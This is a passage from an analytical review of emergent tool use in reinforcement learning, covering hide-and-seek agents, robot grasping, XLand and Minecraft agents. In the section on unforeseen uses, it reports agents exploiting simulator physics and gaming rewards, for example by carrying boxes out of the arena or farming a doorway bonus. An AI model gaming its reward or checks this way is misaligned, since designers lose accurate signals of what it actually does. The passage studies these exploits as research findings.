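The statistics are still ambiguous in other ways. They don't include the direction of movement, so a ramp dragged eight metres towards a fort counts the same as one dragged eight metres away. Because the researchers recorded only the largest movement, one box pushed across the room can look the same as three. The number of locked boxes also doesn't show whether they form a shelter. The figures can show when behaviour changed, but someone has to watch the rounds to find out what the agents are doing.

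Movement and locking are measures of use, and an agent can use an object without benefiting from it. The other team's response is better evidence of a benefit. Seekers dragged ramps to the forts, which suggests that the forts had been keeping them out. The ramps probably let seekers in, since hiders started locking them away.

A team's average reward can keep falling after it learns something useful, as the hiders' did after they discovered surf defence. Baker and colleagues suggest that teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time before they could lock every box. Teams of two and three locked 25% and 36% more boxes, respectively, than a lone hider. If a lone hider locked four boxes, for example, a team of three would average between five and six, and some rounds have nine. The average reward covers teams of all sizes, so it includes many rounds in which seekers still had a box to ride.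 The seekers may also have been getting better at surfing.

### Uses that the designers did not foresee

Box surfing works because the simulated agents move by applying a force to themselves, whether or not they are touching the ground. If an agent grabs the box it is standing on, the box moves with it. A real person standing on a crate can't drag it along this way, because pushing themselves forwards pushes the crate backwards. OpenAI writes that it did not know its environment supported some of the strategies that appeared.

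Packt Hub, a news site for software developers, describes three other behaviours that surprised the researchers. In rare cases, hiders that received no penalty for leaving the play area learned to take a box and run away with it endlessly. The -10 penalty for leaving the square removes the incentive to do this. Hiders also learned to get rid of ramps by exploiting how the simulator handles contact between objects. Benson says they pushed the ramps through the outer walls at certain angles. Seekers learned that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle would launch them into the air.

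The same process produced these tricks and the forts. The advantage that PPO uses depends only on rewards and the critic's predictions, not on whether the designers had the action in mind or whether it would work with real boxes. Locking a ramp at the edge of the arena looks like a sensible precaution, and pushing it through a wall looks like cheating, but both raise the hiders' return by keeping the ramp from the seekers. Pushing it out may even work better, since seekers later used the locked ramps to climb onto boxes.

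Baker and colleagues list box surfing both as the fifth of their six stages of emergent strategy and as an example of agents exploiting "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment". By the definition of a tool used here, a surfed box qualifies, because the seeker uses it to improve its chances of seeing a hider. Whether the physics is realistic affects whether the skill would be useful outside the simulator, not whether the box is a tool.

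Most of these exploits also differ from the reward hacking described earlier, in which an agent pushes a box in and out of a doorway to collect a bonus. A surfing seeker does find the hiders, as the designers wanted. Running away with a box is closer to reward hacking, because the hiders stay out of sight but not inside the arena, where the designers wanted them to hide. Without a penalty for leaving, the reward did not require them to stay there.

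Designers can't rule out such exploits by watching the agents for a limited time. Surfing appeared about 270 million rounds after ramp defence, although the flaw in the physics had been there from the start. A team that stopped training at 110 million rounds would have reported four stages and might have thought the simulator was sound.

### How the objects entered training

The main game doesn't explicitly reward tool use, because neither the score nor the boundary penalty refers to objects. The agents also receive no exploration bonus. A small entropy bonus gives an untrained agent a slight incentive to keep trying to grab and lock, since these are two of its three kinds of action. But that bonus doesn't depend on where any object ends up, so it can't explain why the agents build forts.

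Earlier training is not a plausible explanation for the tool use either, because the agents learned from scratch. *AgentGarten* (2026), by contrast, revisits hide-and-seek with a pretrained agent that sees the world only through rendered images.

Objects do enter through the interface, which gives agents a ready-made grab action and a separate input entry for each object. The lock action also helps, though few real objects offer one. Without it, seekers could presumably drag a fort apart, so hiders would have to find another way to hold it together. The network also converts boxes and ramps separately, so it doesn't have to learn to tell them apart.

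Other parts of the setup also encourage tool use. The preparation phase gives the hiders 96 steps to build without interference. Quanta Magazine reports that the boxes are too high to climb without a ramp, which makes them good walls and makes the ramps valuable. The programmers had predicted that the agents would build forts, so the presence of suitable materials was deliberate.

None of this gave the agents the strategy of closing a gap with a box or putting the ramps out of reach first. They had to learn which objects to move, where to take them, when to lock them and in what order. So the claim that they learned what boxes are good for in this game holds up. The run is much weaker evidence that reinforcement learning can teach an agent to recognize and handle objects, because the designers had already solved most of that problem.

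### What three runs of one game can establish

Baker and colleagues plot three independent training runs, each with a different seed (the number that starts the program's random choices). One run would be enough to show that this kind of tool use can emerge. The agreement between the three makes it unlikely that the sequence was a fluke of one seed.

Three runs are weaker evidence of how reliably the sequence appears. Even if all three reached every stage, that result would occur about one time in twenty with a setup that succeeds in only 37% of runs.

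The seeds also vary only the randomness within one design, so they don't show how often a newly invented game would lead to tool use. According to the paper's contribution notes, Baker created an initial environment, Kanitscheider obtained the first results of tool use, and both created the final environment. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that they settled on the final design after seeing some tool use. That is a normal way to develop an experiment, but it means the three runs are not a random sample of possible games.

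Later work offers some further support. In *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained agents in the simpler one-room version of hide-and-seek. Their method starts some rounds from situations the agents have reached before, favouring those where the critic's predictions are changing quickly or are uncertain. For instance, while the agents are learning to build forts, many rounds start with hiders already near a box.

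They explain the benefit with a game in which a player scores only by winning n rounds of rock-paper-scissors in a row. A player choosing at random has a 1 in 3ⁿ chance of doing this, or 1 in 59,049 for ten rounds. If the player can practise the last round first, then the last two, and so on, the play needed grows in proportion to n instead of 3ⁿ.

In hide-and-seek, the method needed half as much play as ordinary self-play with a multi-agent form of PPO to produce all four stages up to ramp defence. The same progression therefore appears under a different training method. The reduction suggests that the original run needed so much play partly because agents rarely reached useful situations. This is not a fully independent replication, because Yi Wu is an author of both papers. The simpler version of the game also penalizes taking objects outside and has only four stages, so the result provides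 no evidence about box surfing.

Some outside researchers were unimpressed by the original run. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the AI company Nnaisense, told Quanta Magazine that he saw no groundbreaking methods in it, and asked whether the result was surprising after AI systems had beaten experts at the video games Dota and StarCraft. He has a point about the methods, which Baker and colleagues also call standard. But standard methods make the result more informative about emergent tool use, because there are fewer special techniques that could explain it.

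In the same article, Marc Toussaint of the University of Stuttgart asked whether such work aims to imitate evolution, which fits agents to one niche, or the ability of humans and higher animals to solve unfamiliar problems on the spot. The hide-and-seek record is evidence of the first. The agents learned to surf over hundreds of millions of rounds, and the record contains no example of a seeker working out what to do the first time it faced a locked ramp. Baker told the magazine that the agents were "so far from anything we would consider intelligent or sentient".

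## Controlled experiments in hide-and-seek

The main training run combined teams, walls, lockable boxes, a well-informed critic and a great deal of play, so it can't show which of these the agents needed. To find out, Baker and colleagues varied these factors and trained new agents. They usually measured progress by how many of the six stages the agents went through or how long the agents took to reach the fourth, ramp defence.

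### Walls, teams and starting positions

In the main game, team sizes, boxes, walls and starting positions vary from round to round. Baker and colleagues removed this variation step by step, keeping the batch size the same throughout.

| Agents per team | Number of boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
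| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 2 (boxes as movable shields) |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | None | 2 (boxes as movable shields) |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Fixed | None | 2 |

All six stages appeared with one hider and one seeker, so agents don't need teammates to learn them. The stages also appeared when the number and shape of the boxes were fixed, though the walls and starting positions still varied.

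Removing the walls had a much larger effect. Larger teams reached only four stages and lone agents only two. In most of the lone agents' games, the hider ran away and used a box as a movable shield, which still counts as tool use. The later stages did not emerge in these games because a hider that carries its cover around leaves seekers no fort to climb into.

Team size made a difference only when there were no walls, probably because hiders had more work to do there. A hider in a room can close a doorway with a box or two, but in the open it has to surround itself with boxes during the 96-step preparation phase, which is easier with help.

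Baker and colleagues conclude that randomization helps new strategies emerge, even though it gives the agents more situations to learn. Every run in the table without random walls had no walls at all, so the table doesn't show how much of the benefit came from randomness and how much from having walls. Their simpler "quadrant" game is closer to the comparison needed. Its interior walls stay fixed and only the positions of the doors vary, yet its agents still reached ramp defence. Walls may therefore help mainly because agents can use them as parts of a shelter.

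The effect of random starting positions is also unclear. Only two settings differ in starting positions alone, and both stopped at two stages. Baker and colleagues report movable shields only in the setting with random positions, so the hider with fixed positions presumably learned to build an ordinary fort. They don't report a run with fixed positions and walls.

Random starting positions may help because they sometimes put a seeker and a ramp right next to a fort, leaving the seeker with less to discover. Chen and colleagues found that their method for choosing starting positions tended to place the seeker close to the walls while the agents were learning to use ramps.

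### Batch size and the critic

Baker and colleagues also varied the batch size while keeping the reward and the rules the same. Each policy update normally used 64,000 fragments of play. With 32,000, training took more time, but the number of rounds needed to reach ramp defence hardly changed. With 16,000 or 8,000, the agents did not reach it.

The paper describes these runs as never having converged, but OpenAI's summary states only that they never reached the stage "in the allotted number of episodes". So the smaller batches may have delayed ramp defence without preventing it.

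Smaller batches make each adjustment noisier, but they don't change the incentive to lock a ramp away. If one fragment in 10,000 contains a successful use of a ramp, a batch of 64,000 contains about six successes on average, while a batch of 8,000 contains fewer than one. Over the whole of training, agents have the same number of successes per round with either batch size, but chance events in ordinary play influence each adjustment more when batches are small. This explains why small batches should slow learning, but not why the limit should fall between 16,000 and 32,000. Stopping training after a fixed number of rounds can also make a gradual slowdown look like a sharp limit.

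A change to the critic gives the clearest evidence about credit assignment. Baker and colleagues limited the critic to the agent's own view instead of giving it the full state of the game. The agents acted on the same observations in both cases, and the critic is used only during training. With the same amount of compute, agents trained with the limited critic learned to use ramps but never learned to defend against them.

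This fits the earlier calculation, in which most of the credit for preparing had to pass through the critic. It may also explain why progress stopped at ramp defence in particular. A hider inside a fort usually can't see a ramp that it has locked at the edge of the arena. A critic with the same view has to rely on memory to predict that this fort is safer than one with a loose ramp nearby. If the critic's prediction barely changes when a hider locks the ramp, the hider gets little credit for doing so.

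The result holds for one computing budget, and Baker and colleagues describe the full-information critic as essential "at the given scale". A limited critic might work with more training. But the reward didn't change, so the experiment shows that agents can fail to learn to use a worthwhile tool because the algorithm assigns credit poorly.

The agents' attention mechanism was less important. When Baker and colleagues replaced it with a simpler network that only pools the entries for the objects, the agents needed more rounds but slightly less time, because the simpler network requires less computation.

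### Easier and harder materials

Baker and colleagues found that the amount of play the agents needed could increase drastically depending on some choices about the objects, such as the minimum number of elongated boxes and whether each agent has its own lock or shares one with its team. They give no figures for these comparisons. Elongated boxes probably help because they cover more of a gap than square ones, so a hider needs fewer boxes to make a shelter. A shared lock probably helps because a hider can unlock and move a box that a teammate has put in the wrong place, which it presumably can't do with individual locks.

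Both choices change how likely a clumsy attempt is to produce a working fort, without changing the reward. This supports the earlier point that an interface can make tool use easier to discover without rewarding it. The 25 million rounds before the first forts are therefore specific to this set of boxes and locks, and can't serve as a general estimate of how long tool use takes to emerge.

### Changing the rules of the game

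Baker and colleagues also changed the agents' goal or environment. These variants test whether the agents find a use for boxes that suits the new rules, or whether this kind of training produces forts regardless.

The quadrant game has one ramp and a corner room with one or two doors. Two boxes start inside the room. Agents can't lock ramps in this version, so the hiders instead kept the ramp from the seekers by pulling it into the room and then blocking the doors. In one round, one hider fetched the ramp while the other dragged a box out of a corner and passed it to its teammate.

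The penalty for taking objects outside may have influenced what the hiders did with the ramp, though it doesn't reward them for blocking a door. In the main game, hiders sometimes got rid of ramps by pushing them through the outer walls. In the quadrant game they would have lost points for this, so the room was a better place for the ramp. The quadrant game is useful evidence that agents adapt their use of objects to the rules, even though its reward refers to objects.

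#### Forts around food

In the version with food, five pellets appear near each other in the middle of the arena. The hiders earn 1 point per pellet on each step in which they eat it, so food can earn them up to 5 points per step, compared with 1 point for staying hidden. They can eat only after the preparation phase, and only when the food is close and visible and no seeker can see any hider.

The hiders learned to build their fort around the food. The amount they ate fell as the seekers learned to chase, rose as the hiders learned to build forts, levelled off when the seekers learned to use ramps, and rose again as the hiders learned to deal with the ramps. The amount eaten is better evidence than box movement that the forts helped, because eating depends on staying hidden, not just on handling boxes. But both teams were changing at the same time, so it doesn't measure how much the forts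 contributed on their own.

A harder version has a single piece of food, which disappears when a hider gets close and reappears somewhere else in a central square. A small fort is no longer enough, since the food may reappear outside it. The three hiders have eight elongated boxes and no walls to build against. Baker and colleagues varied the size of the square:

- When its side was 1/6 of the arena's, the hiders learned to enclose the whole square after about 15 billion samples of play.
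- At 1/5, they learned the same thing after about 45 billion.
- At 1/4, they settled on a small fort that protected only themselves, and ignored the food.

The boundary of the square is 20% longer at 1/5 than at 1/6, yet the hiders needed three times as much play. A plausible explanation is that a nearly finished large fort is no better than no fort, because seekers can see or walk through the gap. Hiders that have learned to build a small fort reliably earn the reward for hiding, and they would have to give up some of it while they practised building a larger one.

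This explanation assumes that the larger fort was possible and worth building at 1/4. Eight boxes may not have been enough to enclose the square in the time available, in which case ignoring the food would have been the right choice. An experiment could test this by starting some rounds with the large fort nearly complete and checking whether the hiders learned to finish it.

#### An unexpected trap

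In the "food protection" game, the hiders' score depends on protecting food pellets rather than staying out of sight. The arena holds 50 pellets, spread over a central square two thirds as wide as the arena. When a seeker collects a pellet, all the seekers gain 3 points and the hiders lose the same amount. Three hiders have seven elongated boxes and 100 steps to prepare while two seekers stand still. For the last 60 of the round's 200 steps, the hiders can't move.

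Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort over as much food as possible. Instead, after about 70 billion samples, the hiders had learned to push the motionless seekers into a corner and fence them in with two boxes so they couldn't escape. Two hiders pushed the seekers while the third waited at a distance, then brought a box once the others had moved out of the way.

Trapping two seekers in a corner takes far fewer boxes than enclosing an area two thirds of the arena's width on each side, and it protects all the food. The trap is therefore a good solution, and since the designers didn't foresee it, they probably didn't build it into the reward. But it depends on a rule they chose, because the hiders could push the seekers around only while the seekers were unable to move during preparation.

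After the preparation phase, hiders also lose 1 point for being too close to the outer wall, and this penalty changed how they used the boxes. When Baker and colleagues removed the penalty, the hiders learned the trap in half as much play, and one of them stayed inside it with the seekers. When the penalty applied throughout the round, learning took twice as long, and the hiders stood near the centre and used a long box to push the seekers towards the corner. A penalty on the hiders' position thus gave them a reason to use a box as a pole, so checking whether a reward refers to an object isn't enough to predict what agents will do with it.

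### Competition and exploration bonuses

Baker and colleagues argue that competition is a better way to get agents to learn useful things about objects than an exploration bonus. As a comparison, they trained agents in a similar arena with a bonus and no game to play. Their count-based bonus was

bonus = 0.1 / √N(S)

where N(S) is the number of times that state S has occurred. All the agents and objects started in one quarter of the arena, so that there were new places to reach.

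Agents moved boxes the most when S contained only the boxes' positions on the floor. They moved them less when S also contained the boxes' rotation and velocity, and much less when it contained everything in the agents' observations.

A simplified calculation suggests why. The method sorts each number into one of 30 bins, which gives 900 possible positions for a single box. To keep finding new positions, an agent has to push the box around the arena. Adding one angle and two velocities raises the number of combinations to 30⁵, or 24.3 million. The agent can then find new states by spinning the box or nudging it back and forth. If S also contains the agent's own position and velocity, the agent can find new states without touching a box.

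Baker and colleagues also tried random network distillation, an exploration bonus meant for large observations. It uses one neural network with fixed random weights, which turns each state into 64 numbers, and a second that learns to predict those numbers from the states the agent visits. The prediction error serves as the bonus because it is usually small in familiar states and large in new ones. With the full observations, this method produced slightly more interaction than counting did, but the problem remained.

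The bonus that produced the most box movement referred only to boxes, so that behaviour doesn't count as emergent tool use in the strict sense. The bonus based on full observations also refers to boxes, but among many other things. Baker and colleagues conclude from the comparison that such bonuses require someone to pick out the interesting parts of the state by hand, and that self-play doesn't. Their conclusion is fair as a claim about the reward.

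The broader conclusion that competition may scale better as environments become more complex is harder to support with these data. The researchers compared the agents mainly by how far boxes and agents moved, which they call a proxy for meaningful interaction. An agent that keeps pushing a box around scores higher on this measure than a hider that slides a box one metre into a doorway and locks it, although the hider has made much better use of the box.

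OpenAI also observes that hide-and-seek agents build shelters, while agents given bonuses move objects about in a seemingly undirected way. But the comparison changed several things at once, because the hiders had an opponent and earned points for staying out of sight, while the other agents had a bonus but no task or opponent. To isolate the effect of competition, one would also need agents that hide from something that never learns, such as a moving camera. To test whether a bonus helps, one could add it to the hide-and-seek reward and see whether shelters appear sooner.

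The randomization experiments give the claim about complexity some support, because agents in arenas with walls went through more stages than agents in arenas without them. This shows that competing agents can make use of a richer environment, but not that an agent with a task and a good exploration bonus would do worse there.

According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the designers wanted strategies that a person might try, but early versions of the playground had no boundaries. Some of the resemblance to human behaviour is therefore due to the designers' repairs to the environment, which qualifies the claim that competition leads to more "human-relevant" skills.

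### Do the skills carry over to other tasks?

If hiders have learned something general about boxes, they should learn other tasks with boxes faster than an untrained agent. Baker and colleagues tested this by resetting the last layer of the networks of agents trained in hide-and-seek, then training those agents on new single-agent tasks. They compared them with agents that started from random weights and agents that had trained with a count-based bonus.

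| Test | What the agent has to do | Agents trained in hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes go behind walls and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than agents trained with a bonus |
| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and come back | Slightly better than both groups |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an unknown order, using ramps to get between rooms | Slightly better than both groups |
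| Construction from blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both groups |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder with eight boxes | Same final score as untrained agents, but slightly slower to get there |

In the object counting test, unlike the others, the agent stays in one place and its policy doesn't change. A small added network learns to predict the count from the agent's memory, so the test measures what the agent already tracks.

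The shelter result is the most surprising because the hiders had spent their training building shelters. One possible reason is that the new task is easy to learn from scratch. At each step, 100 imaginary rays run from the edges of the room towards the cylinder, and the agent loses 0.001 points for each ray that hits it. An agent therefore gains a little from every ray it blocks, even if the shelter is far from finished. In hide-and-seek, a partly built fort may earn no reward. Hiders in the original game also build shelters for themselves and their teammates, often with their teammates' help, rather than for a cylinder.

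Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents' skills are "entangled" with the game, which makes them hard to reuse in further training. They think the agents did better on three tests because they reused what they had learned about interpreting their observations, and that the other two tests would have required reusing whole skills. OpenAI notes that the agents can clearly move objects precisely enough to build a shelter, but that a small amount of new training isn't enough for them to apply this skill elsewhere.

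Another experiment supports this explanation. Baker and colleagues took a policy from each of the six stages and trained it on the same tests. Later policies did better on lock and return, where the sixth-stage policy scored 20% higher than the first-stage policy. This suggests that the agents' memory or navigation had improved. The stage made little difference on the two building tests, where the first-stage policy, which had not yet learned any tool use, did about as well as policies that could build forts and lock ramps away. On object counting, the first-stage policy did better than all the others, so further training had removed whatever had helped it.

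Among agents trained with bonuses, those that had learned to handle boxes better because their bonus counted only box positions also did better on three of the five tests, including shelter construction. Skill with boxes can therefore carry over to a new task in at least some cases, even without competition.

The hide-and-seek agents coped with small changes to their own game. Baker and colleagues tested them, without further training, with four to six hiders instead of at most three, or with three or four ramps instead of two. The hiders' reward fell only gradually as these numbers increased, and it stayed nearly constant when there were more boxes than in training. The agents had evidently not memorized how to deal with particular numbers of objects.

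These results cast doubt on the idea that the hiders acquired a general understanding of shelter. They don't count against the claim that tool use emerged, because an agent can use boxes very well in one game without being able to use them in another. Several of the tests also reward handling objects directly. In lock and return, for example, the agent receives 5 points for locking the box and further points for getting closer to it, so even successful tool use there wouldn't be emergent.

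### Attempts to repeat the result

Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, trained flying agents in an arena with doors and windows. They left out ramps because the agents could fly over walls. Hiders received 0.001 points for every frame in which they were hidden, plus a reward for each door or window they closed with a movable prop. The hiders learned to make shelters, but because this shaped reward included using props, the experiment doesn't test the original claim that tool use can emerge without explicit reward.

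Kamal and colleagues trained the hiders on four levels of increasing difficulty. These hiders began to build shelters after about 2.3 million steps, whereas hiders trained without the levels had learned only to run away after 3.3 million. This supports the idea that easier starting tasks help agents discover a use for objects. It doesn't show that the hiders needed the easier tasks, because 3.3 million steps is very little training by the standards of the original study.

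Kamal and colleagues report that their hiders learned to build shelters 22.7 million steps sooner than OpenAI's. They subtracted 2.3 million steps from 25 million, but the 25 million in the original study are whole rounds of 240 steps each, or 6 billion steps. OpenAI's hiders therefore took about 2,600 times as many steps, not 11 times as many. The comparison of batch sizes has a similar problem. Kamal and colleagues compare their 3,072 steps with OpenAI's 64,000, but OpenAI's batch contained 64,000 fragments of ten steps each, or 640,000 steps. Even the corrected figures are little help in judging which method is more efficient, since the arenas, bodies and rewards are so different.

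Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023) replicated the experiment much more closely in *SRL*, using a system they built to run reinforcement learning on thousands of processors. They used the same game settings, policy network and PPO settings as Baker and colleagues, and their agents went through the same four stages up to ramp defence. The agents reached that stage up to three or five times faster than in the original study, depending on the hardware. Mei and colleagues attribute this partly to a faster system and partly to fresher data. In a large distributed system, the policy may have changed by the time the trainer receives a round of play, and learning from outdated rounds is less efficient.

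The researchers then doubled the size of the playground but kept rounds the same length, so the hiders had to search a larger area for boxes and ramps in the same preparation time. The agents still learned to lock the ramps away, but took almost twice as long with the same computing resources. In one configuration, doubling those resources, which took more than 15,000 processor cores, halved the training time. The first four stages therefore don't depend on the exact size of the original playground.

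As a baseline, Chen and colleagues ran ordinary self-play in a small quadrant game with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. This also produced all four stages. Unlike in OpenAI's version, agents could lock the ramp as well as the box.

Neither group reports box surfing or the defence against it, so their evidence for repeatability covers only the first four stages. Yi Wu is an author of both papers and of the original study. The study by Kamal and colleagues has no author in common with the original, but it used a different reward.

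## Simulated agents and robots without an opponent

An obstacle can make an object worth using, just as an opponent can. In *Learning to Grasp the Ungraspable with Emergent Extrinsic Dexterity*, Zhou and Held (2022) trained a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper to pick up a large, flat box lying in a bin. The box was too wide to grip from above, and the floor of the bin kept the robot from putting a finger underneath to grip it from the side. The robot learned to tip the box up by pushing it against the wall of the bin.

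### A robot that uses a wall

In a typical successful attempt, the robot pushes against the side of the box with its upper finger. The wall keeps the box from sliding away, so the box tilts. Once the lower fingertip is beneath the box, the robot lets the box drop onto it and adjusts its grip. Sometimes the robot instead stands the box on its side and grips it in that position.

With every term written as a penalty, the reward at each step is

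r = −50ΔT − 2Δθ − 200(d₁ + d₂ + … + d₆)

ΔT is the distance between the gripper and the desired grasp, and Δθ is the difference in their orientation. The desired grasp is a position relative to the box, so it moves with the box. Six markers show where the gripper would be in that position, and each d is one marker's depth below the table top, or zero if the marker is above it.

The last term makes this a shaped reward. One marker a centimetre too low reduces the reward as much as four centimetres of distance from the grasp, so tilting the box increases the reward even before the robot can grip it. The reward encourages an intermediate step that the wall makes possible, but it has no term for the wall or for pushing against anything, so the use of the wall is emergent by the strict definition. A fixed wall counts as a tool only on a broad definition, since Qin and colleagues would require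 the robot to attach the tool to its hand.

Zhou and Held trained new policies with parts of the setup changed. With the full setup, the robot succeeded in 100% of simulated attempts after fewer than 4,000 training attempts of 40 steps each. When they removed the penalty for a grasp below the table top, the success rate fell, because the gripper more often settled close to the blocked grasp without moving the box. With a reward of 0 for success and −1 otherwise, the robot learned much more slowly. The wall was just as useful under that reward, so learning was slower because the robot had more difficulty discovering how to use it.

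Policies that never had a wall had a 0% success rate, and the robot pushed the box off the table. This is some evidence that the task requires a wall, but it isn't conclusive. Other researchers have had robots slide flat objects to the edge of a table to grasp them, and something similar might work here. It is safer to conclude only that this training method found no solution without a wall.

Unlike box surfing in hide-and-seek, this use of an object works outside the simulator. Zhou and Held ran the policy on a real robot without further training, and it lifted the target object in 78% of 100 attempts, spread over ten test cases. A policy trained without variation in the simulated physics succeeded in only 33%. The better policy was trained on boxes of different sizes, weights and surfaces, in ranges that widened as it improved. Although it was trained only on boxes, it lifted a plastic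 container in all ten attempts. It lifted a box weighted with eight erasers in only four of ten.

The designers still made the wall easy to discover. They put the box in a bin because they wanted the robot to exploit its surroundings. During the main training, the box started either against the wall or within 2 centimetres of it. They also chose a controller that lets the gripper yield when it meets resistance. A stiffer one lowered the success rate. The training algorithm turned some failures into useful examples by treating a position the gripper had reached as if it had been the goal.

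The robot had no earlier training, and its observations covered only the gripper, the object and the desired grasp. They had no separate entry for the wall, unlike the observations in hide-and-seek, which had one for each box. This one case is enough to show that an agent can learn to use an object in a way that isn't rewarded, without competition.

### An improvised ramp in XLand

Zhou and Held's robot learned one task by practising it. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) studied what agents do with objects in tasks they have never practised. They trained agents at DeepMind in XLand, a simulated 3D world whose terrain, objects and goals vary from task to task. Each agent receives a description of its goal, such as being near a purple pyramid. Play lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, and the agent receives a reward of 1 on every step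 when its goal is met and 0 otherwise.

In one hand-made test, the purple pyramid was on an upper floor with no ramp leading to it, a situation that the program generating the training worlds never produced. The agent walked around the block supporting the upper floor and began throwing objects around. After about five seconds, a slab landed with one end resting on the upper floor. The agent used a gadget that freezes an object for five seconds, walked up the slab and reached the pyramid. Its internal prediction of future reward rose sharply once the slab was in position.

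The goal in this test did not involve slabs, but goals in XLand are built from relations such as holding an object, being near it or putting it on a particular floor. Slabs are one of the four object shapes, so during training agents earned rewards for finding, carrying and placing the same kinds of objects that they might later use as tools. Early generations also trained with a procedure that encouraged them to change the state of the world, and later generations learned partly by imitating earlier ones. By the time of the test, the agent already had a strong tendency to handle objects and experience of walking up ramps, and only combining the two was new.

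The episode also leaves open how much of the solution was luck. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent may have thrown the slabs to look for a hidden ramp, or may have learned to disturb its surroundings when it doesn't know what to do. An agent that throws slabs around will occasionally make a ramp by accident. Freezing the slab is better evidence of skill, because it kept an accidental ramp usable. Testing this would require more than one episode, to compare how often the agent freezes slabs that lead somewhere with how often it freezes slabs lying flat on the floor.

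XLand also doesn't settle whether agents need opponents, because training included two- and three-player games, many of them competitive. When the XLand agents played hide-and-seek, which was not a training task, the most advanced hider ran away from the seeker, often up a ramp and round to the far side of a platform. Stooke and colleagues don't describe any agents building forts. An opponent and movable objects were evidently not enough for the XLand agents to come up with the OpenAI agents' strategies without practising the game.

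### Why Minecraft agents earn rewards for pickaxes

In the video game Minecraft, a player who wants a diamond has to make a series of tools. The player needs a wooden pickaxe to collect stone, a stone pickaxe to collect iron ore, and an iron pickaxe to collect the diamond. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) trained an agent called DreamerV3 to do all this from scratch, without human examples.

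In each episode, the agent received 1 point the first time it obtained each of twelve items: six materials (logs, planks, sticks, cobblestone, iron ore and iron ingots), a crafting table, a furnace, three kinds of pickaxe and the diamond. It also lost 0.01 points for each heart of health it lost and gained 0.01 for each it recovered. The pickaxes are tools in the ordinary sense. The agent earned reward for obtaining a pickaxe and not for digging with it, but making the pickaxe is the hard part, so this isn't emergent tool use in the strict sense.

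Hafner and colleagues took the list of items from an earlier Minecraft competition. The length of the task explains why such a list helps. An experienced human player takes about 20 minutes to find a diamond, which *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) puts at 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. DreamerV3 uses a discount factor of 0.997. If the diamond were the only reward, then at the start of a 24,000-step episode it would be worth

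0.997²⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁻³²

This is effectively zero. Twelve rewards spread evenly over the same period would be 2,000 steps apart, and a reward 2,000 steps away keeps about 0.25% of its value. That is still very little, but the first few items take far fewer steps, so the agent can start learning from them.

A discount factor closer to 1 would preserve more of the diamond's value, but the agent would still have to find a diamond before it could learn from one. If an untrained agent had a 10% chance of getting from each item to the next, it would complete all twelve stages in one episode in a trillion. Hafner and colleagues trained their agent for 100 million steps, or about 2,800 full-length episodes. With a reward for each item, the agent can learn to collect logs reliably, then to make planks, and so on.

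The intermediate rewards alone were not enough. Hafner and colleagues gave three other learning algorithms the same rewards, and none found a diamond, although several got as far as the iron pickaxe. All ten DreamerV3 runs found at least one, but by the end of training the agent obtained diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes. The interface also helped, because the agent could craft items with ready-made actions instead of moving materials around on a screen.

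Dreamer 4, the agent in the 2025 work on scalable world models, attempts the diamond task with raw mouse and keyboard actions. It learns from 2,500 hours of recorded human play and doesn't interact with the game during training. It is still unknown whether an agent could discover pickaxes from a reward for diamonds alone. Success by an agent like Dreamer 4 would be weak evidence that one could, even if it needed no intermediate rewards, because the recorded players already knew how to make and use tools.

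### Recent robots and evolved bodies

In more recent work, the robot most similar to Zhou and Held's learned to use a table. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robot arms on six tasks with the same reward for all six. The robot receives 1 when the target object is in its goal position, up to 0.1 for how close the object is to the goal, and up to 0.1 for how close the gripper is to the object. It also receives small penalties for large or jerky movements and a large one for unsafe or physically invalid states.

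In one task, the robot has to screw a leg into a piece of furniture. The trained robot picks up the leg, pushes it against the table to get a better grip and then screws it in. The reward has no term for pushing the leg against the table. In another task, the robot has to insert a drawer. It flips the drawer over repeatedly and pushes it into place without getting a firm grip on it. A third task requires the robot to push a block up against a wall, but the designers made the wall part of the task, so its use is less informative.

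Yin and colleagues made these strategies easier to find by varying where attempts start. The gripper may start away from the object, next to it, or already holding it, or the object may start partly in place. The agent first learns to succeed from positions near the goal, then from earlier and earlier ones. Chen and colleagues used a similar method for hide-and-seek, but selected starting positions based on what the agents were learning at the time, whereas Yin and colleagues kept the same mixture throughout.

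The starting positions don't show the robot how to get from one to the next, so it has to discover the push against the table. The interface does provide some help, because the designers allowed larger rotations of the wrist than of the other axes to encourage twisting, which matters for screwing in the leg.

In simulation, the robot attached the leg in 94% of attempts. A version that worked from camera images did so in 56% of attempts on a real robot. Yin and colleagues report that some strategies involving fine contact, such as turning a peg by pressing it against the back of its hole, often failed in reality. These strategies depend on details that the simulator gets slightly wrong. It isn't clear how much the robot relies on the table in the leg task. Training it with the leg unable to touch the table would help answer that.

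The rewards in these robot studies still include terms for getting closer to the goal. *Dexterous Grasping with Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward without such terms, in which a robot receives 1 for grasping a cup and 0 otherwise. But grasping a cup doesn't require a tool, and the paper describes learning directly from this reward on a real robot as inefficient. It is hard to reward only success on tasks that demand more skilled use of objects, because an untrained robot may never succeed, and the same problem arises in Minecraft.

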